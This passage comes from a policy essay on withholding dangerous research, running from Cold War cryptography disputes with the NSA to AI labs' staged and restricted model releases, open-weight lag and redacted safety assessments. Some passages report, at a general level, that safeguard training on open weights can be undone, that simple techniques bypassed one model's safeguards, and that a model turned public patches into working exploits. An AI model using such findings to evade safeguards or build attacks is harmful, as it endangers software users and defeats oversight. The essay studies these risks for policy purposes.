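Third, existing law could not prevent the harm. Inman said that he knew of no limits on publishing private cryptographic research within the United States, which contradicted Meyer's reading of ITAR. Secrecy orders applied only to patent applicants whose inventions were not already public. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* had called on Congress to clarify the government's role. Inman wanted a law like the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons even when private researchers produce it.

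His final premise was that the government could restrict a small core of dangerous results without stopping research. In the 1979 speech he proposed that the government bear the burden of proof, obtain a court's approval and compensate anyone who lost money. As proposed, these conditions would have protected researchers much better than the secrecy orders did.

Inman weakened his second premise in 1980, when he told Congress that none of the ideas published so far was new to the government. The agency's staff worried about what the same researchers might find over the next ten years. He was therefore asking them to accept limits because of a forecast based on secret knowledge. He suggested that the House intelligence committee could examine the evidence and report its conclusions, but cryptographers still could not have tested his reasoning.

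### The academics' replies

Hellman made the case for civilian cryptography in a 1977 memorandum to Schwartz. He accepted that secrecy had helped the Allies in the Second World War, but argued that businesses had since come to depend on computers, and that weak commercial ciphers would expose them and private citizens to theft and surveillance. The argument also concerned national security, because foreign agents might attack the economy through its computers.

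Inman took the point seriously enough to visit researchers in California. He had been puzzled by their interest, because as far as he knew the only buyers of encryption outside governments were drug dealers. The researchers told him that industry would soon need ciphers that the government was not going to provide. That need meant suppressing a paper would harm security in a way Inman's argument had left out, although publishing a particular paper could still be harmful.

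The academics also doubted that restrictions would keep much from foreign governments. Diffie, Hellman and Merkle had made their discoveries without secret information, so mathematicians abroad could presumably do the same. David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, pointed out that governments already had ciphers that nobody could break in practice. This argument is strongest for the Soviet Union, which had its own experts. The NSA also read other countries' messages, and countries with less skilled codemakers had more to learn from American journals.

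Davida told Congress that theory and application often differed little in computer science, because a microprocessor let people turn an abstract procedure into a working cipher machine almost overnight. He meant that nobody could restrict the dangerous applications without also restricting basic research. But the same fact supported Inman's fear that foreign governments could quickly put a published idea to use. In a 1980 report to Congress, the Commerce Department had played down the danger of technical publications in general, because readers usually need help from a technology's developers to use it, but by Davida's account cryptography was an exception.

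In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers concluded that ITAR was unconstitutional where it required scientists to get permission before disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraint", which stops speech before it happens. The lawyers thought a review requirement might still be lawful if it had precise guidelines and procedural safeguards. Later that year a federal appeals court upheld export controls on technical data about rocket and missile parts, but the Justice Department did not think this settled the question of ideas. Inman disagreed with the department's opinion, and no court ruled on the matter during the dispute.

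Finally, many academics distrusted the NSA as a judge of their work. They suspected it of weakening the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the government adopted for unclassified data in 1977. Inman called this allegation "totally false" in 1979, but documents declassified since then show that the agency pressed IBM, which designed the cipher, to shorten its key from 64 bits to 48. The two settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key left an attacker with 1/256 as many keys to try as a 64-bit one. Corrigan-Gibbs calls Inman's statements "misleading, if not incorrect". An agency that preferred civilian ciphers it might one day break could not easily persuade researchers that it was judging their papers only by the danger to the public.

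Both men later had second thoughts. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign users had adopted strong encryption more slowly than he expected, so the damage was smaller than he had feared. He would now ask how soon the new systems could protect American companies if he faced the choice again. Hellman still thought his predictions had been right but regretted how he had reached his decision. He said that in the heat of the dispute he had stopped asking what was right and thought about the effect he could have on the world.

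### The Public Cryptography Study Group

Inman's bill made no progress in Congress, which wanted fewer Pentagon restrictions on trade, so voluntary cooperation was the remaining option. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group with NSF money, and the group first met in March 1980.

Its nine members were:

- the chairman, Werner Baum, who had led Davida's campus at the time of the secrecy order;
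- Daniel Schwartz, the NSA's general counsel;
- Davida, for the IEEE's Computer Society;
- Ira Michael Heyman, a law professor about to become chancellor of the University of California, Berkeley;
- Jonathan Knight, of the American Association of University Professors;
- one representative each from the IEEE and three societies for computing and mathematics.

Schwartz asked the group to accept provisionally that open cryptography could sometimes endanger national security, because secrecy rules prevented him from proving it. In May the members voted 7 to 1 to consider a system of prior restraint, leaving open whether they would recommend one. Cipher Deavours, a mathematician who attended as an observer, complained that few members knew anything about cryptology and that some had consulted for the NSA. The House Committee on Government Operations objected that by September the public members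 still had not received the Justice Department's opinion on free speech.

The group considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was needed. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary scheme. An early draft had allowed the government to try to block a paper if the author and the NSA could not agree. The final recommendation, in 1981, left the decision to authors and publishers.

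The scheme worked as follows:

1. The NSA, after consulting the professional societies, would say which research areas it wanted to see.
2. Authors in those areas could send it a manuscript when they submitted the paper to a journal.
3. The agency would reply promptly and explain any changes or delays it wanted, as far as secrecy allowed.
4. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two of them chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
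5. The author and the journal could publish whatever the outcome.

Only Davida dissented. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge useful for real cipher systems, that a voluntary scheme could lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA could cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary. This voluntary scheme did not lead to a compulsory one. His concern about how the NSA could use the report was reasonable, given that seven of his colleagues had agreed to discuss prior restraint without seeing the evidence for it.

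By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It found security problems in only two, and Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with how they were resolved. The field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so participation was probably substantial, but Wallerstein doesn't say how many relevant papers authors did not submit for review.

The NSA was not fully satisfied either. Because journals and the agency received papers at the same time, a manuscript could reach outside readers before the security review was finished. Officials worried most that a "blockbuster", a radical breakthrough, might get out this way. Voluntary review was weakest in this case, since an author with a breakthrough had the most to gain from publishing quickly.

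This scheme bent the openness norm but did not break it, because cryptographers who heard nothing from the NSA, or disliked what they heard, were free to publish. Gregory Breit's wartime committee, by contrast, could count on editors to hold back physics papers. Authors used the scheme for about a decade. Inman recalled that it "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. Relations between the NSA and academics were still strained by then. In August 1989, after someone circulated a paper on codes over the government's objections, Davida told the *New York Times* that the NSA had "bullied the academic community", a remark quoted in MDWiki's *George Davida*.

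Wallerstein doubted that other fields could easily copy the arrangement. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and few papers raised problems. The reviewing agency also used cryptography and understood the research. In a larger field, officials would have found it much harder to tell which papers mattered.

### The Corson report and NSDD-189

Wallerstein wrote his account for a National Academy of Sciences panel on scientific communication and national security, led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the panel's main conclusion was that trying to obtain security through secrecy would discourage scientific work and eventually weaken American technology so much that security would suffer. The panel also recommended limiting the use of contract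 clauses, such as the one the NSF had put in Adleman's grant, to control scientific information.

The Corson panel still accepted a small grey area of sensitive university research in which the government might impose restrictions short of classification (formal state secrecy). President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), of September 1985, gave officials less discretion. It set the policy that the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. Fundamental research here means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. If national security requires control of such research when it is federally funded at universities and laboratories, the government must classify it. Agencies may not restrict how researchers conduct or report unclassified research of this kind unless a statute allows them to.

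Classification is much harsher than a request to delete a paragraph, but it makes officials take responsibility. Somebody with legal authority has to decide that the work is secret, preferably before the grant begins, so that a researcher can turn down the money. An official who applies informal pressure can discourage publication without having to defend a decision. Relying on classification leaves officials fewer choices when an unclassified project unexpectedly produces a dangerous result. They can still ask the authors to hold something back, as American officials did with the H5N1 papers, but the authors can refuse.

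NSDD-189 left two large gaps. Its exception for statutes kept export controls and invention secrecy in place, and it covers only federally funded research. Under the executive order in force during the NSA dispute, officials also could not classify a private research result that drew on no government secrets unless the government acquired a property interest in it. A company that made a dangerous discovery with its own money was therefore largely outside the system that the directive described.

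Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, confirmed in November 2001 that NSDD-189 remained in effect. It is probably still in force in 2026, though newer rules that tighten the conditions for federal funding don't settle the question. AAU, an association of research universities, describes provisions in the defence acts for fiscal years 2025 and 2026 that limit Pentagon funding for fundamental research with certain institutions. Those provisions restrict researchers' choice of partners rather than what they publish. The July 2026 policy on pathogen research comes closer to conflict with the directive because it includes a duty to protect national security information. If agencies used that duty to hold back unclassified papers, they would revive the kind of informal control that NSDD-189 was meant to rule out.

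## Staged release and restricted models: AI, 2019 to 2026

The companies that build the leading AI models mostly fund the work themselves, so NSDD-189 hardly applies to them. They decide whether to publish a paper and, often, whether to release the model too. In 2019 OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 for nine months, then let anyone download it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI limited some of their most capable models to vetted users, while other developers, only months behind, still gave away their models' weights.

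### Why a model is harder to control than a paper

A trained model consists mainly of numbers, called weights or parameters, that a computer adjusts during training. Building a working model from a paper takes skill, time and often a lot of money, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on a suitable computer without understanding it.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) pointed out that each part of an AI publication helps different people. A scientific insight helps experts who had almost reached it. Code helps less skilled people, because experts could write it from the paper. Weights help people who cannot afford to train a model.

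Nobody can recall released model weights or a published paper, but a developer that releases weights also gives up its means of preventing misuse, such as monitoring and banning users. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that this loss is permanent. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can often undo that training.

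Withholding weights also has drawbacks. People can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it, and rely on it without worrying that the provider will change or withdraw it. Some safety research also requires access to the weights, including some of the work AISI does.

Companies also publish fewer papers than they once did, and in 2026 they withheld some cryptographic findings.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model, but withheld the training data, the training code and the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake product reviews, comments and news articles. OpenAI called its plan a staged release and "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing computer security's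 older term for coordinated disclosure.

*The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) reports that some AI researchers supported the decision and welcomed the discussion, while many prominent researchers were very critical. One of the critics, Zachary Lipton, suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a way to create hype. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected that such models were not dangerous. When his team later published a similar model in full, he said that such models did carry dangers and that researchers therefore needed access to them.

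Other groups soon built similar models. A University of Washington team made Grover, which wrote fake news so that researchers could study how to detect it. The team published the code, gave the larger model's weights to researchers who asked by email, and released them to everyone several months later.

In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published a replication of the full GPT-2. They wanted to show that an attacker could easily do the same, which would make partial publication pointless. Gokaslan also told Shevlane and Dafoe that delays in computer security often last only about a month, while OpenAI's had lasted several. The replication is good evidence that capable outsiders could rebuild GPT-2 within six months, but weaker evidence that ordinary fraudsters could, because the students knew the field and had OpenAI's paper to work from.

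Meanwhile OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August, and gave outside research groups early access. It released the full model on 5 November, saying it was more willing to do so because readers found the model's text only slightly more credible than the August version's. It also reported that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. Its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI thought too low to rely on alone. In an earlier report it had concluded that coordinating releases with other developers was difficult but possible.

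OpenAI had also seen no strong evidence of misuse. This could mean that GPT-2 was never very dangerous or that the delay worked. The first looks more likely because the students' version had been public since August, but ten weeks is a short time to notice misuse.

OpenAI bent the openness norm with GPT-2 but did not break it, because it gave a reason for withholding this one model and eventually released it. Whittlestone and Ovadya noted that even before GPT-2, few AI researchers always published the code, data and models needed to repeat their work. They traced the dispute over GPT-2 to different beliefs about how much harm misuse would do compared with concentrating power in a few laboratories, whether withholding would work, and how soon more dangerous models would arrive. People who thought such models would arrive soon had a reason to practise restraint with GPT-2, even if it was harmless.

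### When publication helps defenders

Both sides in the GPT-2 dispute borrowed arguments from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe, then at Oxford, doubted that these arguments applied to AI and proposed a way to work out whether publishing a piece of research would help attackers more than defenders.

Publication helps attackers less if they could get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other. It helps them more if they can understand the work, if it contains most of what they need, and if they can use defensive knowledge to attack. Moderately capable attackers therefore gain the most, because they can use research that they couldn't have produced themselves.

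Defenders also gain little from knowledge they already have or could easily find. Otherwise, the benefit depends on how many people will start working on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. The effects on attackers and defenders both matter more when an attack could do more harm.

Publishing a software flaw usually does well on this test, at least after the maker has had time to prepare a patch. Programmers can often write one within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Shevlane and Dafoe contrasted this with a researcher's 2003 paper showing how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only simple remedy was to replace the locks, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

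They expected much AI misuse to resemble the master key, because AI can imitate people, and the weakness this exploits is often a useful social habit. In one of their examples, criminals committed fraud by imitating a chief executive's voice on the phone. The table compares publishing an ordinary software flaw with publishing a model that can imitate voices.

| Question | Software flaw | Voice model |
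|---|---|---|
| Could attackers get it anyway? | Often, because flaws are plentiful and easier to find than scientific discoveries | Some states could build one, but most fraudsters could not |
| Could they use it? | Easily, if working attack code comes with it | Few could use a paper, but many could use a finished tool |
| Does it warn defenders? | Yes, if they did not know about the flaw | Only a little, once voice fraud has been in the news |
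| Does a good defence exist? | Usually a patch | Staff can call back to check, or software can screen calls, but neither is complete |
| Can the defence spread? | Quickly, through updates | Slowly, because every company has to change its habits |

Publishing the voice model would therefore probably help fraudsters more than their victims. The laboratory could instead warn companies about the fraud, publish a paper without the weights, or give a detector to banks and telephone companies.

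Shevlane and Dafoe had two doubts about detectors. The first was that a freely available detector could help fraudsters avoid detection, because the Grover team had found that when it used a detector to filter the model's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect. The second was that a detector for faked voices might require companies to monitor private calls, pay for a lot of computing and put up with false alarms.

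"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (2020) tentatively concludes that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than disclosure does in computer security. The paper leaves out other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress and outside scrutiny of laboratories, so research can still be worth publishing even if doing so reduces security.

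One of Shevlane and Dafoe's rules is harder to accept. Researchers often argue, as Joliot did in 1939, that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. The rule excludes this argument and has researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This prevents them from using one another as an excuse to publish. But if some developers are certain to publish, a developer that follows the rule will overestimate what its own restraint achieves.

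### Claude Mythos and GPT-Rosalind

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and said it would not release the model to the public. It still published a long system card describing the model's abilities and safety tests, whereas in 2012 the biosecurity board had wanted to withhold parts of the H5N1 papers themselves.

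Access went to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws before attackers had similar models. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The price was $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens, but Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

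In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

OpenAI did something similar in biology. On 16 April it announced GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model that clearly outperformed its public models in chemistry, biology and experimental design. *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (Ostrovsky, TIME, 2026) reports that OpenAI reserved the model, at least at first, for "qualified customers" in a "trusted access program". GPT-5.4-Cyber, announced the same month, was also unavailable to the general public.

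The public soon got a version of Mythos. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for general release. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, which according to InfoQ (2026) was the same underlying model as the new Claude Mythos 5, but with guardrails. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed its new safeguards made the release safe. Vetted users could get Mythos 5 itself.

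Within three days of the release, an export control directive from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to take both models offline. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July. With the government's approval, a set of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5. TechRadar's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* reports that OpenAI also delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The company first gave the model to a small group of vetted partners and shared their details with the authorities.

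By November the arrangement had become routine. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes separate verification programmes for security teams and life scientists. The price had fallen to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and by default Anthropic kept users' data for 30 days to check for misuse. The public Fable 5.2 was again the same underlying model, with safeguards that block or limit what it does in risky areas.

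GPT-2's full release in 2019 let anyone download the model. Fable's release let anyone pay to use it, but only on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. Hosting models this way made controlled access much more practical than it was for the H5N1 papers. A virologist who learned the critical mutations would know them for good, but a company can cut off a Mythos user who turns out to be untrustworthy.

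### Who chooses the users

Some people outside the programme accepted Anthropic's choice. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, thought that the security risks were credible and that giving trusted teams extra time was "a reasonable trade-off".

Others asked who should make such decisions, which CSET (2026), a research centre at Georgetown University, described as the broader question behind the TIME article. Whittlestone and Ovadya had warned in 2019 that less openness could give a few wealthy groups too much control over AI. They wanted established procedures and institutions to govern release decisions, so that laboratories could not cite the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves.

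Glasswing's first members fit that concern, since many were among the world's largest technology companies. Choosing them also made good defensive sense, because billions of people depend on their software. But by June Anthropic had admitted only about 200 organisations to the programme, while it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced tools.

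The concern about power remains when the government is involved. The blog post *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* objected to the Trump administration's part in holding up models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It warned that an increasingly authoritarian government might use such influence to shape how models describe the world. Academic cryptographers in the 1970s had similar doubts about letting the NSA judge their papers, but they could ignore the agency's advice, whereas Anthropic took its models offline when it received the directive.

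A commentary in Lawfare objected that restricting access could not work for long, no matter who chose the users. It called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urged governments to improve their defences, because everyone would eventually have a model like Mythos on a desktop computer. That prediction depends on whether other developers keep releasing their models' weights.

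### Which developers still release their weights

Leading Chinese developers still release the weights of their models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the most important open-weight releases since 2023. Meta's Llama models appear regularly in 2023 and 2024, but the entries from February to August 2026 are all from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot AI. On 4 November, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was the strongest open-weight model at the start of December.

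In August, Z.ai decided to delay releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners got access first, in controlled environments. Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch by warning about open-weight models with advanced cyber skills.

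*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and never got past those of the protected Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of two earlier Chinese open-weight models.

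American developers are divided over whether to release their models' weights. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models private, although OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. Amazon released the weights of Ergo, the best American open-weight model, on 1 December 2026. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that another big American laboratory returned to open weights over the summer, and that Washington considered banning them but decided against it. In the general ranking that Mozilla used in September, the top four models were closed and the next four were open.

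Releasing a model's weights does not make it fully open. None of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined included the training data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Researchers can run and study these models, but they cannot fully check how the developers made them.

Z.ai bent the norm of sharing weights when it delayed one model's release for a stated reason and a fixed time. Anthropic withholds weights by default, and by that measure the norm has broken there.

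### How much time withholding buys

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a given level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. It roughly indicates how long a developer can keep an ability from people who want to use it without restrictions.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identified the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high as the best open-weight model on an index of general ability. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, estimated a longer lag in cybersecurity. AISI ran its own cybersecurity tests, and Epoch AI also measured general ability.

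| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best models since January, on average | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |

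Open-weight developers may be slower to catch up in cybersecurity than in general. AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April, and a sudden jump by closed models leaves open-weight developers more to match. But there are other reasons for the difference.

The estimates cover different models and dates. Barry's appeared almost three weeks before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, so it could not include the model Raschka used to estimate a three-month lag. The lag also grows every day until a better open-weight model arrives. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later.

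The measured lag also depends on the test. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, deliberately or not, so public tests may understate the lag. Even within cybersecurity, AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks that test particular skills, but nearly seven months behind on a long simulated attack against a company network.

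Raschka also counts only publicly available closed models and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. His starting point for Ergo is the release of Fable 5 on 9 June. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview nine weeks earlier, so the gap between what a laboratory has and what anyone can download may be considerably longer than his figures.

The delay for Mythos was shorter than Anthropic had expected. In June it thought many other companies would have similar models within six to 12 months. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, less than five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues counted GLM-5.3 among the "similarly capable models" they had been waiting for.

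A few months are useful only if defenders fix their software in that time. The Glasswing partners made a good start by finding 10,000 flaws, but Anthropic said in June that checking, reporting and patching flaws had become the bottleneck.

Publishing a security fix can give attackers information. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) examines the period between Mozilla publishing a fix for Firefox and users receiving it. The AI model GLM-5.3 identified the flaws from the published fixes and built working attacks on six recent versions, for about $1,000 each. Shevlane and Dafoe's favourable view of software disclosure assumed that patches spread quickly, but a few weeks between publication and delivery is now long enough for an attack.

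In October a wave of serious flaws became public, and Nathan Lambert, who has long studied open models, wrote *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He thought the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise. He also saw reports of strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working, because more people were repairing software.

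## Telling security reasons from commercial ones in AI labs

When Anthropic limits a model to vetted users, everyone can still see that the model exists. When a company never submits a paper, there is no public sign that the paper exists, and even outsiders who hear about it can't tell whether the company was protecting its profits or the public.

AI labs sometimes withhold research for both security and commercial reasons. Suppose a lab finds a way to train a model with half the usual computing power. Publishing the method would save its rivals a lot of money, and it would also help careless developers build dangerous models sooner. The sales department and the safety team would both advise against publishing, and the managers might not know which argument had persuaded them.

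### The GPT-4 report

For about a decade, big technology companies attracted academics partly by promising to let them keep publishing. Semafor reported that after the release of ChatGPT, leading AI companies began asking employees to keep results secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers.

OpenAI predicted in 2018 that it would publish less. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as the reasons for withholding details of the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, training method and dataset construction. The report did not specify which reason applied to which detail.

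The report still included much else, such as exam results, a long account of risks and a method for predicting a large model's performance from small ones. OpenAI's engineers trained models with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power than GPT-4 and fitted a curve of the form L(C) = aC^b + c. Here C is the computing power used in training, L is the model's error in predicting the next piece of text, a and b are constants, and c is the error that would remain however much computing power they used. The curve predicted GPT-4's final error accurately.

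Outsiders could not check this result. OpenAI had measured the error on its internal code, and its chart gave computing power only as a fraction of the amount used for GPT-4, so the absolute figure stayed secret.

*Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) complained that OpenAI's GPT-4 report lacked almost all the details needed to understand the model's architecture. It could only speculate that the model was close to a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each input. OpenAI's secrecy therefore also hindered people working on defences.

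### The embargo at Google DeepMind

The commercial motive is clearer at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing seven current and former scientists there, that the laboratory had made publishing research harder. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) describes stricter vetting and more bureaucracy.

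According to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), DeepMind held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, in 2017, and Google's competitors built products on it.

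According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind blocked some papers completely, including ones with sensitive information about Google's Gemini models and ones with comparisons that made Gemini look bad.

All these accounts rely on the same newspaper investigation, so they do not confirm each other. Testimony from seven insiders is good evidence that the rules existed, but it cannot show how many papers the rules stopped. A six-month delay alone would only bend the openness norm. But if researchers had to argue for publication, commercial pressure had broken the norm for that class of papers.

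### Measuring what companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on what they disclose about their models, covers more of the industry than interviews at one laboratory can. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reported in December 2025 that companies were withholding key information. The index can show that companies disclose less than before, but a missing answer counts the same whether a company is hiding a danger, protecting a trade secret or not bothering to reply.

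Counting papers has a similar weakness, because it can show that the public has little evidence to examine, but not why. In 2019 a team including John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies the reliability of research, examined the publications of health start-ups. Healthcare Dive reports that the most valuable of them, Intarcia Therapeutics, was worth $5.5 billion but had published only six papers on one of its main products, none with more than 50 citations.

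For AI companies, such a count could also mislead in the other direction. The GPT-4 report would count as a publication, probably a highly cited one, even though OpenAI left out how it built the model.

### Safety information that came late

Safety findings should be easier to publish than training methods, since they mostly help others take precautions. At a 2024 summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, Google and other companies promised to report publicly on their models' abilities and risks. Yet Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that explains how a developer built and tested a model. A spokesperson said on 2 April that one was "forthcoming", but Fortune (2025) found a week later that it still had not appeared. OpenAI had also published the system card for its Deep Research model weeks late.

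Fortune (2025) reported that Google published a simplified six-page model card three weeks after releasing the model, and that British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust. Haste or secrecy could explain the delay equally well. Security is a poor explanation because the public was already using the model.

In these cases, companies were late with safety documents, which is different from suppressing finished safety research. The evidence for suppression is weaker. A rule against papers that make Gemini look bad could easily stop one that reported a safety flaw in Gemini, but ITdaily's account does not establish that this happened.

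### What Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment

METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the study.

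METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR was free to state its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

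METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence was an index combining many tests, on which the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. But other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

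METR also drew on the redacted evidence in reaching its judgement, so outsiders cannot check why it settled on a figure near two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration.

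A second document shows what a redaction can hide. In August Anthropic had said in a public risk report that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version, which METR had read and in which Anthropic's central estimate was a factor of just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

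METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Readers of the public version missed this doubt, which mattered for judging Anthropic's safety position.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster.

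Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in late November. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December, giving the same two reasons as McCandlish and refusing to let the committee see the redacted material. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

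The worry about speeding up other developers could reflect security or commercial motives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for companies to "pace the frontier". If AI is advancing dangerously fast, sharing instructions for speeding it up is dangerous, but a leading company would also want to hide them from its rivals.

### Four tests of motive

A company's stated reason for a restriction may fit both security and commercial motives, so its conduct is better evidence. A restriction meant for security should differ from a commercial one in four ways.

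| Test | Security restriction | Commercial restriction |
|---|---|---|
| What does the company withhold? | Only the details that would help someone cause harm | Anything a rival could use, and perhaps anything embarrassing |
| When does it end? | When a defence exists, or when the details are widely known anyway | When the company no longer gains from it |
| Who is told? | Reviewers, officials and even rivals, if they can reduce the danger | As few people as possible, especially among rivals |
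| Would the company withhold it if it had no commercial value? | Yes | No |

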